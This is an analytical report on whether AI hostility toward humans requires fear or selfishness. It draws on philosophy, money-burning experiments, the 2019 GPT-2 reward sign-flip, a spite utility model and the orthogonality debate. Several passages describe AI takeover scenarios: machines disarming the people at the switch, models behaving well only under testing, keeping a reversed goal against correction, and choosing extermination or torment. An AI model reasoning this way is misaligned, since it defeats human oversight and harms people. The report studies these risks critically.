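The machine does seem to have a minimal kind of fear. It treats the person at the switch as a threat and prepares to avoid or remove him. On a motivational theory of emotion, that preparation is the most important part of fear. If we accept this, machines can have one of the supposed roots of hostility without having evolved. They wouldn't necessarily become hostile, since Yudkowsky's argument about retaliation gives a planning machine a reason not to let fear develop into hostility.

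The paperclip maximizer is only partly selfish. It values its own survival only for the sake of making paperclips, so if someone offered to melt it down and replace it with a machine that makes twice as many, it should accept at once, provided it believed the offer. A selfish agent would refuse. But selfishness also involves giving other people's interests little or no weight, and in this respect the paperclip maximizer is worse than almost any selfish person. This disregard for others would get people killed, even though the machine has no self-love.

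The fact that a machine did not evolve therefore doesn't show that it is safe, however we define fear and selfishness. If goal-directed self-protection counts as fear or selfishness, a machine can have these traits without evolving, and if it doesn't count, a machine can still do great harm without them.

Shermer objects that a computer must have emotions if it wants anything. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who says that an AI with wants will live in a world of rewards and punishments, including those from humans. Shermer's claim is doubtful, because Deep Blue wanted to win at chess, in Dennett's sense, and had no emotions that anyone could find. Chorost is right that a machine with goals has something to lose, so people may be able to deter it. But having something to lose also gives the machine a reason to disarm the people who can punish it.

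According to the reply on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the danger comes from a machine's efforts to stay alive and gather resources, whatever its motive. But the motive still affects what would end the danger, since an easier source of atoms might satisfy the paperclip maximizer but not a machine that hated people.

### Breeding a selfish machine

So far the machine has cared about itself only as a means to its goals. Dan Hendrycks thinks competition could make AI systems selfish in a fuller sense. As Boudry explains it, the argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their differences, and some differences help them survive and reproduce. Hendrycks says AI already meets these conditions. Models from different companies differ, each generation builds on the last, and the successful ones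 survive in the market. He expects companies and governments to adopt whatever AI systems help them beat their rivals, and he thinks the systems that win out will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Boudry, who wrote a paper on this with the philosopher Simon Friederich, accepts that the three conditions hold but says they leave out who does the selecting. His test for domestication is control over reproduction. A dog breeder decides which dogs mate, and a company still decides which models it develops and releases. Fierce competition between companies also need not make their products aggressive. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers want safety. Even a hostile government would want weapons that obey it.

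The comparison with airlines has a weakness, because everyone can see a plane crash, but a company may not see a model's faults. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that a human breeder can act only on "external and visible characters". A company can reject models that behave badly in its tests, but a model that behaved well only during tests would pass. Such selection could favour concealment even though nobody wanted it.

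Selective breeding still might not favour selfishness. Yudkowsky imagined somebody breeding AIs by testing them on problems and keeping the best, while their goals changed at random. He thought this would probably produce an AI whose terminal goal was to solve whatever problem it was given, since caring about itself would not improve its score.

Boudry does agree with Hendrycks that if people let very intelligent machines compete without choosing the winners, the machines might well evolve a lust for dominance. His example comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the perfect soldier by walling off a huge jungle and letting millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them. Such robots might be driven to fight even when fighting served no other goal. It is less certain that they would attack people, since they would have evolved to fight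 other robots.

### Whether killing everyone would be worth the trouble

The paperclip argument shows that a machine could gain something by killing people, but not how much. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this question in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI completely indifferent to humanity.

Soares argues that such an AI might not leave us alone even if it could mine asteroids, because it could take the Earth's living things as well. Taking them would be worthwhile if they yielded more energy than the AI used to collect them. By his own rough recollection, burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI might also surround the Sun to collect its energy, and everyone on Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligent machine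 might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first.

People do leave some animals alone. Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that many of the remaining horses are here because somebody likes them. An AI that liked having people around might spare them too, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion, or even one in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on gods they doubt exist. He argued that an AI that cared about us even slightly would probably let us live, because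 that preference would outweigh the resources it gave up.

Christiano didn't find this very reassuring. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. AIs at war with one another might need every resource quickly, and a fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to make sure of winning. He also mentioned that AIs "may just not like humans very much".

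Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no feelings about us either way. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build its own improved version rather than keep the original humans.

Neither of them had measured anything, and Christiano's fractions are guesses about machines that don't exist. But if he is roughly right, hatred matters more than Yudkowsky's line about atoms suggests. If killing everyone would gain a powerful AI a billionth of its resources, but it is slightly fond of people and letting them live is worth two billionths to it, it spares them. If it slightly dislikes them instead, it has a reason to kill them even when their atoms aren't worth collecting.

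## People who pay to harm others: whether human malice comes from fear or self-interest

According to step 2 of the by-product claim, hostility arises only from fear or selfishness. People who believe this presumably learned it from watching other people, so it should at least be true of humans. Philosophers debated this long before anyone tested it by experiment.

### Butler, Hume and Schopenhauer

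The English clergyman Joseph Butler argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that people bear one another no ill will when emulation and resentment are absent. By emulation he meant the wish to equal or surpass the people we compare ourselves with. He thought nobody loves injustice or treachery for its own sake. People commit them to get money or some other good, and even the worst would rather get it innocently if that were as easy and effective. Butler likewise thought that the envious man wants to be equal or superior to others, and drags them down only as a means to that end.

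This sounds like the by-product claim, but resentment is a very large exception to it. In his eighth sermon, Butler separates sudden anger from settled resentment. He thinks sudden anger is an instinct for self-defence, like shutting our eyes when something seems about to fall into them. A defender of step 2 could reasonably count it as related to fear. But settled resentment responds only to what looks like a wrong, so harm alone won't produce it. Butler's evidence is that a story about a villain makes us want him punished, even if the story is fictional or his plan fails. We are in no danger from him and have nothing to gain from his punishment.

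Butler also thought that revenge could be as disinterested as kindness. One man may knowingly ruin himself to destroy an enemy, and another to save a friend. Butler says in his eleventh sermon that neither acts from self-love. To refute his own view, we would have to find ill will in somebody who had no rival and no grievance. Step 2 is easier to refute, because we would only need to find ill will that came from a grievance and involved neither fear nor self-interest.

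David Hume, in *Of malice and envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), defines malice as an unprovoked desire to harm someone "in order to reap a pleasure from the comparison". He says we judge our own fortunes by other people's, much as the same water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one, so another person's misery makes our own life seem better. Envy also depends on comparison, but another person's enjoyment provokes it. He thinks it is strongest between people of similar position. A common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, and a poet seldom envies a philosopher.

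The malicious man in this account has not been provoked, but he does get something out of the harm. Revenge is a response to provocation, and it may bring no such benefit. In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume says that people may pursue vengeance so eagerly that they knowingly neglect their own interest and safety.

In the main text of the *Enquiry*, Hume doubted that anyone had ever felt malice that was both unprovoked and disinterested. He suggested that even the emperor Nero's cruelty might have been the effect of "constant fear and resentment". To prove him wrong, one would need a person who harmed somebody without provocation and gained neither an advantage nor a flattering comparison by doing so. This is a demanding standard, and Hume's own vengeful man, who is a problem for step 2, does not meet it.

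The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, writing about a century later, thought that malice was one of three basic incentives. Egoism aims at one's own good, compassion at the good of others, and malice at their suffering. To show how strong egoism can be, he remarked that many a man would kill another just to grease his boots with the victim's fat, and then wondered whether this was an exaggeration. Such a man would be acting from egoism, not malice, because he wants the fat and would presumably get it without hurting anyone if he could. For Schopenhauer, any cruelty committed for its own sake is a counterexample to the view that people only pursue their own good.

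Schopenhauer also says that ill will usually comes from clashes between one person's egoism and another's, and that envy is among its main sources. This is consistent with his list of incentives if a motive can persist without the motive that produced it. Two neighbours might quarrel over a strip of land, and one might end up wanting the other ruined, whoever gets the land. His hostility arose from self-interest, as step 2 requires, but it is no longer a means to anything. Schopenhauer's view therefore conflicts more clearly with step 1, which says that hostility is never basic, than with step 2.

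### Burning other people's money

Reason (2002) tells an old Russian joke about a peasant who has one cow and hates his neighbour for having two. When a sorcerer offers the peasant a wish, he asks the sorcerer to kill one of the neighbour's cows.

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald looked for something similar in the laboratory. They put people into groups of four, gave them nearly equal amounts of money and had them play a gambling game on computers. During the game, two players in each group received extra cash, and all four knew about it. Players could then anonymously "burn" other players' money, but only by giving up some of their own.

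Players gained nothing by burning other players' money. Celse (2021) points out in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* that standard economic theory assumes people maximize their own welfare, so it predicts that nobody will burn money. According to innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62 per cent of the players burned money.

Zizzo and Oswald also varied the price of burning and found that people who wanted to burn were not easily put off by the cost. The price elasticity was mostly below one, which means that when the price rose, the amount burned fell by a smaller percentage. For example, if doubling the price made a player burn a third less, that player would spend a third more on burning.

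Fear could still have played a part, since a player might burn other people's money because he expected them to burn his. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reports an experiment whose design makes this explanation much weaker. Every player decided whom to burn, but the experiment carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. If a player's decisions took effect, nobody else's did, so he had no burning to retaliate for or protect himself against. Almost half of the players burned money anyway, and burning removed about 23 per cent of the other players' earnings. This is less than in the earlier experiment, so some of the original burners may have been retaliating in advance, although the two experiments aren't similar enough for an exact comparison.

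Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, studied pairs of players who each decided how much of the other's money to destroy. Neither could make any money by doing so. In one version, victims could tell what their partner had done. In another, some money also disappeared at random, so victims couldn't be sure their partner was responsible. Players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions when they could hide in this way, and far less often when they couldn't. Fear seems to have held the players back, which is roughly the opposite of the role step 2 gives it.

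None of these players was trying to do serious harm. The sums were small, the victims were strangers, and some players may have felt they were supposed to destroy money because the experimenters had given them a way to do it. Wanting a stranger to have less money is also much milder than wanting him dead. But the experiments are still a problem for step 2 if they show that people will harm others when they are not in danger and gain nothing by it.

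### Whether envy is selfish

A defender of step 2 can reply that the burners did gain a better position relative to other people, and there is good evidence that rank matters to them. Zizzo and Oswald found a strong correlation between a player's wealth or rank and how much of that player's money the others burned. In Zizzo's later experiment, about three in four subjects seemed to be "rank egalitarian", meaning roughly that they wanted to level the ranking. Butler would have called this envy and seen the burning as a means to equality.

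This reply is reasonable and testable. If people burn only to improve their position, they should be equally happy to rise or to see others fall, and they should leave alone anyone who is already below them. The peasant in the joke doesn't fit this prediction. He could have wished for a second cow, which would have made him equal to his neighbour and given him more milk. He was free to choose either way of becoming equal and chose the one that left him poorer, so equality can't be all he wanted.

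Real burners didn't care only about rank either. Zizzo and Oswald found that many of them, especially the disadvantaged ones, cared about whether the other person deserved the money, and that this was "not simply a matter of relative payoff". If they had wanted only to move up, it wouldn't have mattered how the people above them got their money.

Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found a related pattern. In one of their games, a computer gave random incomes to anonymous members of a group of four, who could then reduce one another's incomes. The same people also played public goods games, in which a free-rider benefits from others' contributions without contributing. Those who showed a stronger preference for equality in the income game were more willing to punish free-riders, and the researchers suggest that both kinds of behaviour may come from one disposition. It might be a sense of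 fairness, as we would expect from Butler's account of resentment. However, a free-rider normally ends up richer than the contributors, so punishing him also makes incomes more equal, and the result doesn't cleanly separate resentment from dislike of inequality.

The defender can still reply that the burners wouldn't have paid to burn unless it gave them some satisfaction. On this view, their hostility was selfish because they were paying for pleasure.

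Butler argued in his eleventh sermon that a desire isn't selfish just because it is mine and satisfying it pleases me. If it were, no creature could ever act from anything but self-love, and someone who gives away all her money to strangers would be as selfish as a thief. Hume adds that punishing an enemy pleases me only because I am already angry with him, so the pleasure can't explain why I wanted to punish him.

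At this point step 2 has become unfalsifiable. We can ask its defender to describe in advance a hostile act that would not count as selfish. Suppose a man pays to harm a stranger who can't hurt him, ranks below him, and will never find out who did it. If this is selfish merely because the man enjoyed it, no behaviour could refute step 2.

Explaining this harm as self-interest also abandons the ordinary idea of selfishness. A selfish player keeps his own money and doesn't mind how much the others have. The players who gave up money to make others poorer behaved unselfishly, though unpleasantly.

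Concern for rank is harder to classify. It is certainly concern for oneself, so perhaps we should grant the defender that it counts as self-interest, in which case step 2 explains much of the burning. But unlike money or food, rank can be gained only if someone else falls relative to the person gaining it. If caring about rank is selfish, then some selfish people do want others to have less, and they will keep wanting this however rich they become.

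### Frightened animals and frightened people

Fear causes some attacks. In 1962 the physiologists Marvin Wasman and John Flynn reported that they could produce two kinds of attack in cats by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Depending on the place they stimulated, a cat either hissed and struck with its claws or quietly stalked a rat and bit it. Researchers now usually distinguish defensive aggression from predatory aggression along these lines.

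Defensive attack fits the by-product claim well, since the animal looks frightened and is trying to get rid of a threat. Predatory attack is a weak counterexample. A cat has no reason to fear a mouse, but it hunts for food and need not wish the mouse any harm beyond what it takes to eat it.

Fights between animals of the same species are more like human quarrels. The psychologists Robert and Caroline Blanchard found that a male rat attacking an intruder in his territory aims mostly for the intruder's back, while the intruder, defending himself, tends to bite at the attacker's face. The resident is neither cornered nor hunting. He may still be protecting his access to food and mates, so a defender of Step 2 could call this selfish too. Step 2 fits animals fairly well overall, but partly because it is hard to tell whether a rat ever wants another rat to suffer or only wants it to leave.

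In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people were optimistic and more willing to gamble. In this respect angry people were more like happy people than frightened ones. If anger were a kind of fear, we would expect angry and frightened people to see danger in similar ways. Lerner and Keltner's explanation was that frightened people tend to feel that events are uncertain and out of their control, while angry people tend to feel certain about what happened and able to do something about it.

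Lerner and colleagues (2003) found the same contrast outside the laboratory, in a national sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear increased people's estimates of the risks they faced and their plans to take precautions, and anger reduced both. This pattern held for emotions the researchers induced and for emotions people already had.

These findings are compatible with fear sometimes leading to anger. A driver who is nearly hit by another car may be terrified for a second and furious for the rest of the day. Telling him that he is safe would ease fear, but it won't ease his anger, because he already knows he is safe and still thinks the other driver should lose his licence.

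### What people who hate want

Hatred lasts longer than either of these emotions, so it is a better test of whether hostility fades when the original danger does. The psychologist Eran Halperin (2008) studied it in Israelis living through a long conflict. He interviewed them about their hatred of other groups, then used questionnaires and a national survey to separate hatred from fear and anger. People who hated tended to think the other group was evil by nature, and they wanted to hurt, remove or even destroy it. Fear went with a wish for safety, and anger with a wish to change what the other group was doing.

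Agneta Fischer, Halperin and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why We Hate*, a review of the wider literature. They argue that we hate people more for what they are than for what they do, and that the goal of hate is to eliminate its target. They count humiliating people or shutting them out of society as elimination, as well as killing them, so their account covers both Aristotle's hater and Jean Hampton's malicious hater.

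The difference between anger and hatred also affects what people will agree to. Halperin and colleagues (2011) made some Israelis angry at Palestinians a few weeks before a peace summit. The anger increased support for compromise among those with little hatred and reduced it among those with a lot. Someone who is angry but doesn't hate may think negotiation can get the other side to behave better. Someone who hates doesn't expect that, because he thinks the problem is the other side's nature.

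This research examines what haters want more than how they came to want it. Israelis and Palestinians have had real reasons to fear each other, and much of their hatred may well have started as fear. Connolly's description of hate as crystallized fear could be accurate for many of them. People's questionnaire answers may also be more extreme than anything they would do. But if hatred can begin as fear and then turn into a wish to be rid of a whole group, removing the danger later may not end it.

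For human beings, then, step 2 is a useful generalization with important exceptions. Fear and self-interest account for attacks in self-defence, many quarrels over property and, if we count concern for rank as self-interest, most envy. They don't account for people who want a stranger punished for what he did to another stranger, or who ruin themselves for revenge. Butler's version fits people better because it includes resentment. On his version, human hostility is nearly always a response to a danger, a rivalry or a perceived wrong. But a person can perceive a wrong without being afraid or selfish, and may be more likely to notice one if he cares deeply about other people.

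## An objective with its sign reversed: hostility without fear or selfishness

In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI trained a language model to write what people liked least. The model was small by today's standards, but the error suggests how a machine could come to act against people without fear, selfishness or a grievance.

### The reversed reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to make the language model GPT-2 write cheerfully. GPT-2 generated several continuations of a passage from a book, each about a sentence long. Paid labellers looked at four at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, *r*. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to produce continuations with higher scores.

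Training on a score alone soon ruins a model's English. In one test without any restraint, GPT-2 produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model, so that training maximized

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the probability that the original GPT-2 writes the continuation, *π* is the probability that the adjusted GPT-2 writes it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. *R* goes down if the adjusted model is much more likely to write the continuation than the original was.

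A code change then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, since GPT-2 would have gained by straying from ordinary language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out in the penalty, so GPT-2 was still trained to write natural sentences, but with a reward of −*r* instead of *r*.

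Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Such text therefore had the lowest scores, and the bug made them the highest. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it started from an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences*, calls the bug remarkable because it led to "maximally bad output" instead of gibberish.

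With the penalty in place, GPT-2 scores highest when it writes each continuation with a probability proportional to *ρe*^(*r*/*β*). Suppose the original model writes a cheerful continuation 99 times in 100 and an obscene one once in 100. The cheerful one scores 2, the obscene one scores −3, and *β* is 0.5. Normal training makes the obscene one vanishingly rare. If −*r* replaces *r*, the obscene one comes up more than 99 per cent of the time. Gibberish stays rare in both cases, because the original model almost never wrote it.

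None of this made GPT-2 hostile. It was completing sentences, and nothing in its training required it to know about the labellers or their disgust. But if a machine could act in the world and its objective measured people's welfare instead of the tone of a sentence, reversing the sign would give it a reason to make people's lives worse.

Reversing an objective's sign is dangerous only if the objective includes human welfare. A paperclip maximizer with its sign reversed would try to reduce the number of paperclips, which would be a nuisance at most. With the same error, a machine designed to benefit people could try to harm them.

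### A negative weight on human welfare

The general form of such an objective is

*U* = *m* + *αh*

where *U* is the value that the machine puts on an outcome, *m* is its own payoff, *h* is human welfare and *α* is the weight it gives to that welfare. If *α* is above zero, the machine is benevolent to some degree. If it is zero, the machine is indifferent, like the one that Nate Soares imagined. If it is below zero, the machine is spiteful, and will give up some of its own payoff to make people worse off.

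Economists use nearly the same formula for people. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, applied it to the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the demand. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish player would accept any demand that left her with something, but real players often reject demands that leave them little. If the demand is $9, accepting gives her $1 and her opponent $9, which is worth 1 + 9*α* to her, so she rejects if *α* is below about −0.11.

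Such a preference can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a machine has three options, with these invented payoffs:

| | Own payoff *m* | Human welfare *h* | *U* if *α* = 0 | *U* if *α* = −0.1 | *U* if *α* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore people** | 10 | 50 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| **Exterminate them** | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Keep them in misery** | 5 | −20 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The standard test of consistency is a set of axioms from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A machine that ranks options by the average value of *U* satisfies all four:

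- Completeness: given any two options, the machine prefers one or is indifferent. It can always compare two numbers.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Numbers are always in order, so it can't go round in a circle.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. At *α* = −0.1, a two in three chance of extermination and a one in three chance of ignoring people is worth 7, the same as misery for certain.
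- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third outcome replaces part of each. The third outcome adds the same amount to both sides.

None of this depends on the sign of *α*. Levine likewise notes that his players, including the spiteful ones, fit within the ordinary assumptions of game theory.

A still simpler machine would have the objective *U* = −*h*. It would give its own payoff no weight, so it wouldn't be selfish, and it would let people destroy it if that left them worse off. It might protect itself to keep harming them. If we call that fear, the fear comes from the hostility, the reverse of step 2 of the by-product claim. Nobody has built such a machine, but its description isn't contradictory, so hostility can be a basic motive for some possible agent even if it never is for a human.

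### More hostility, less extermination

The machine's choice depends on how negative *α* is. Ignoring people beats exterminating them when

10 + 50*α* > 8, or *α* > −0.04

and exterminating them beats keeping them in misery when

8 > 5 − 20*α*, or *α* > −0.15

So the machine ignores people if *α* is above −0.04, exterminates them if it is between −0.15 and −0.04, and keeps them in misery if it is below −0.15.

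In this example, an indifferent machine leaves people alone because exterminating them would leave it 2 worse off. Any harm it does at a lower *α* is therefore due to spite. A slightly spiteful machine still leaves people alone to avoid that loss, while a moderately spiteful one accepts the loss and exterminates them. A very spiteful machine gives up a further 3 to keep people alive and suffering, because the dead can't get any worse off, which is roughly what AM ended up doing.

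In this example, greater hostility makes the machine more likely to kill all humans only up to a point. Beyond that point, more hostility makes extinction less likely, though few people would welcome being spared for this reason. People who worry about a machine that hates humans tend to assume that more hatred always makes extinction more likely.

The numbers are illustrative, and different ones would move the thresholds or remove one of the options. If exterminating people left the machine with 6 instead of 8, it would never be the best choice, and the machine would go straight from ignoring people to tormenting them at about −0.07. If the machine had no means of making life worse than death, extermination would be the worst it could do, however spiteful it was. The zero point on the welfare scale does not matter, because adding 100 to every value of *h* changes all three options by the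 same amount. The result depends on whether some lives are worse than no life, and whether the machine could impose them without giving up too much else.

The formula also gives the amount people would have to offer the machine to leave them alone. At *α* = −0.1, the offer would have to be worth slightly more than 3 extra to the machine. At *α* = −0.3, the threshold is 16. If providing this made people poorer, the spiteful machine would value that loss too, and might accept a little less.

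*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a question on an internet forum, connects outcomes worse than extinction with the GPT-2 incident. The person asking had thought such outcomes would take something like a "negative miracle" until they read OpenAI's post. The incident shows that an ordinary mistake can reverse the sign of an objective. But it lasted one night and involved a model that could only write. For a catastrophe to follow, a sign error in a more capable system would have to go unnoticed until the system could resist correction. The error would be hard to miss if the system began behaving horribly straight away, but easier to miss if it were clever enough to wait.

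### How training could produce spite

A machine could also end up with a negative weight even if all its code were correct, for example because the labels it learned from were wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that reverse what people actually prefer as "ubiquitous" in human feedback. Scattered mistakes mostly cancel out, though. If labellers mark the worse answer as better three times in ten, at random, the better answer still wins seven times in ten. A machine would learn to prefer what people dislike only if the wrong labels outnumbered the correct ones, at least on some topic.

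Training can also produce a spiteful agent when the labels are correct. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways in which training might favour spite. The agent might want to frustrate everyone, those it thinks have done wrong, or members of a particular group.

The simplest way to train a machine to be spiteful is to reward it for beating others. Suppose a machine scores 60 on a task and its rival scores 70. With the same effort, the machine can either raise its own score to 65 or sabotage the rival, which would leave the machine on 58 and the rival on 55. It should raise its own score if its trainers select for high scores, but sabotage the rival if they keep only the winner. Rewarding the machine for its lead means rewarding its own score minus the rival's, which is the spite formula with *α* = −1. The rival in such training would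 usually be another machine, so it is uncertain whether the habit would extend to people.

Spite can also work as a threat. In the ultimatum game, a player with an *α* of −0.25 rejects any demand above $8. An opponent who knows this will leave her at least $2, whereas he could leave a selfish player only a few cents. Training that rewarded the money she took home would therefore favour spite, even though a spiteful player turns down low offers. But this works only if the opponent can tell she is spiteful. Macé and colleagues note that in formal models, selection does not favour such preferences when other players can't observe them.

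A machine could also acquire hostility by imitating people. People often retaliate even when it does them no good, and a machine that learns from their behaviour may conclude that harming wrongdoers is worth doing for its own sake. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain. A machine that observed enough negotiations might infer that negotiators want the other side to do badly.

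The last route is a failure of generalization, in which a machine behaves well in training but learns the wrong lesson. For example, a group of AIs might learn to cooperate because each would punish a cheat forever. Nobody cheats, so nobody carries out the punishment, and training has no chance to correct its harshness. After release, one of these AIs could punish someone forever for breaking a small promise. Macé and colleagues add that a plain desire to punish may be easier to learn than a calculation of when punishment is worthwhile.

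Macé and colleagues suggest several precautions, such as selecting machines on their absolute scores, using fewer games that one side must lose, and filtering the human examples. They don't claim these would work. One difficulty is that we may sometimes want a machine to punish cheats, and a punishment meant to deter can look exactly like one meant to hurt. A possible test is whether the machine still punishes when it is sure nobody will ever find out, since that would deter no one.

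In people, spite tends to occur with sadism, psychopathy and other "dark traits", and a comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that the same may be true of AIs. There is little reason to expect this when the spite comes from a reversed sign, because the reversal changes only one weight in the objective. But a machine that learned spite by imitating spiteful people could well acquire the rest of their character.

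### Whether a minus sign amounts to hatred

Calling a negative weight "hatred" seems to stretch the word. A person who hates refugees has some opinion of them, however unfair, and can usually name a grievance. A machine with a reversed sign would want people to suffer only because someone had made a typing mistake. It would not have judged them evil, dangerous or contemptible, so it would treat a saint and a torturer alike.

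This is right about hatred. This report defines hatred as hostility to someone for what they are taken to be, and the formula contains no opinion of anybody. But the machine still wants people harmed, not merely out of its way. That makes it hostile, and the by-product claim is about hostility. Hume doubted that anyone had ever felt malice that was both unprovoked and disinterested. The machine with the objective −*h* would have such malice, or at least the preference without the feeling.

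The formula can also move closer to hatred. In the full version of Levine's model, the weight that one player gives another is

(*a* + *λb*)/(1 + *λ*)

where *a* is the player's own general kindness or spite, *b* is what he believes the other player's to be, and *λ* is between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 1, a player who is neither kind nor spiteful gives a weight of −0.25 to someone he believes is at −0.5, and a weight of 0.25 to someone he believes is at 0.5. Levine found that *λ* could not be zero if the model was to fit the ultimatum results. His players respond to whether their opponents are nice people rather than to whether a particular move was fair, which is close to Aristotle's view that we hate people for their character. A machine that used this rule would be evaluating people and turning against those it judged badly. An appraisal theorist might accept that evaluation as a rudimentary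 appraisal, while a feeling theorist would still want to know whether anything hurt.

The simple version may be worse because it involves no grievance. Someone who hates people because he thinks they are cruel might hate them less if enough of them were kind to him, and so might a machine that followed Levine's rule. The simple version's negative weight does not depend on any belief about people, so no evidence about them could change it.

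### Whether an intelligent machine would reject the goal

It is hard to believe that a highly intelligent machine would devote itself to a goal that came from a typo. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) argues that machines of this kind make no sense. His example is an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put them all on a dopamine drip against their will, but his argument would also apply to an objective with its sign reversed.

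Loosemore says that any intelligent machine knows its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities may be off, it has to cut its searches short, and its designers make mistakes. The story works only if the nanny replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the drip is the result of such a mistake. Loosemore thinks it could say this only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The nanny would then be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it was not. He expects a machine that intelligent to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context and of what its programmers meant. In the same way, a machine with a reversed sign could read the engineers' notes, see that they had intended a plus, and correct the sign.

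In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very stupid system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But an agent can be good at pursuing a goal that is pointless, or even irrational in some richer sense. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day, and he could still plan skillfully to act on that preference.

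On this view, Loosemore confuses two kinds of mistake. If the machine has a false belief about how to reach its goal, it has reason to accept a correction, which would help it reach that goal. But if the engineers gave it a goal they didn't intend, the machine can know this and still have no reason to change the goal. Suppose the machine with an *α* of −0.1 considers resetting it to zero. Its future self would then ignore people, which is worth 5 by its present standard, instead of exterminating them, which is worth 8, so it leaves *α* alone. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Spite can therefore pass the test of reflective stability, because the machine could understand exactly where its motive came from and still keep it.

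There are exceptions here too. Bostrom points out that an agent may benefit from changing its goals if others can see them. A spiteful machine might give up its spite to win the trust of trading partners. Similarly, a machine that wasn't spiteful could become so to make its threats more believable.

Loosemore's argument is stronger when the goal itself refers to what people intended. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to him, describes a nanny whose goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a particular state. Nobody could persuade this nanny that it had misunderstood happiness, because happiness isn't part of its goal. But if a machine's goal was to do whatever its engineers had meant, and one of the calculations it used to work that out had a reversed sign, it would have a good reason to fix the calculation. If the goal itself was reversed,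 understanding the engineers better would only make the machine better at doing the opposite of what they meant.

*The domain of orthogonality* draws on moral philosophy to argue against Bostrom that, if moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, many combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible. Spite would presumably be among the first goals ruled out. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths. A machine would have to understand suffering quite well to cause it efficiently, but torturers also understand suffering and seldom stop because of it.

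The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, so it doesn't show how likely a spiteful machine is. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower thesis, that people able to build an AI of human ability could give it any of an extremely wide range of goals. Even this thesis doesn't establish which goals they would choose.

Separately from the argument from incoherence, Loosemore says that every intelligence known to work at the human level (about seven billion when he was writing) balances many weak constraints against one another rather than maximizing a single explicit formula. Today's neural networks are closer to this than to the logical machines he was criticizing. Such a system may have no single number for a bug to reverse, and its attitude to people might be spread across millions of connections.

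That may not make it hard to reverse. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment on an advanced reward model, a descendant of the kind that scored GPT-2's sentences. It was trained further on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer marked as better. Its preferences also reversed in seven subject areas outside that training, and more completely than those of the language model it was built from. A reward model only gives scores, but developers use such models to train systems that act.

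## Sydney and emergent misalignment: hostility learned from human writing

A language model can produce hostile statements about people without a reversed sign. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it wanted to engineer deadly viruses. Two years later, researchers trained a model to write unsafe code and found that it also recommended enslaving humanity. Neither model evolved, and no engineer designed the hostility, so both cases bear on step 4 of the by-product claim.

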